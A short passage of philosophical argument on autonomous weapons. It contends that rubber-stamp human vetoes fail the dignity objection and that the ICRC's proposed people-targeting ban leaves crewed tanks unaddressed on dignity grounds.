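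Supervision alone also doesn't meet the objection. An operator with a few seconds to veto each of a hundred strikes doesn't consider anyone as an individual. Keeping that operator would satisfy a rule about human control without giving the victims the consideration that dignity is supposed to require. Someone who takes the objection seriously should support either requiring a person to select each human target, with enough time to think, or banning autonomous weapons that target people.

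The objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity by killing people whom no one has considered has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles, since missiles carry no one. Tanks and aircraft are harder cases because they count as equipment but often have crews. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let one attack a tank, killing soldiers whom no one had considered. The ICRC defends this distinction between people and equipment mainly on practical grounds, since a tank is easier to recognise than a human fighter and less likely to change status before the strike. These are good reasons to expect fewer unlawful deaths, but they don't answer the objection about dignity.
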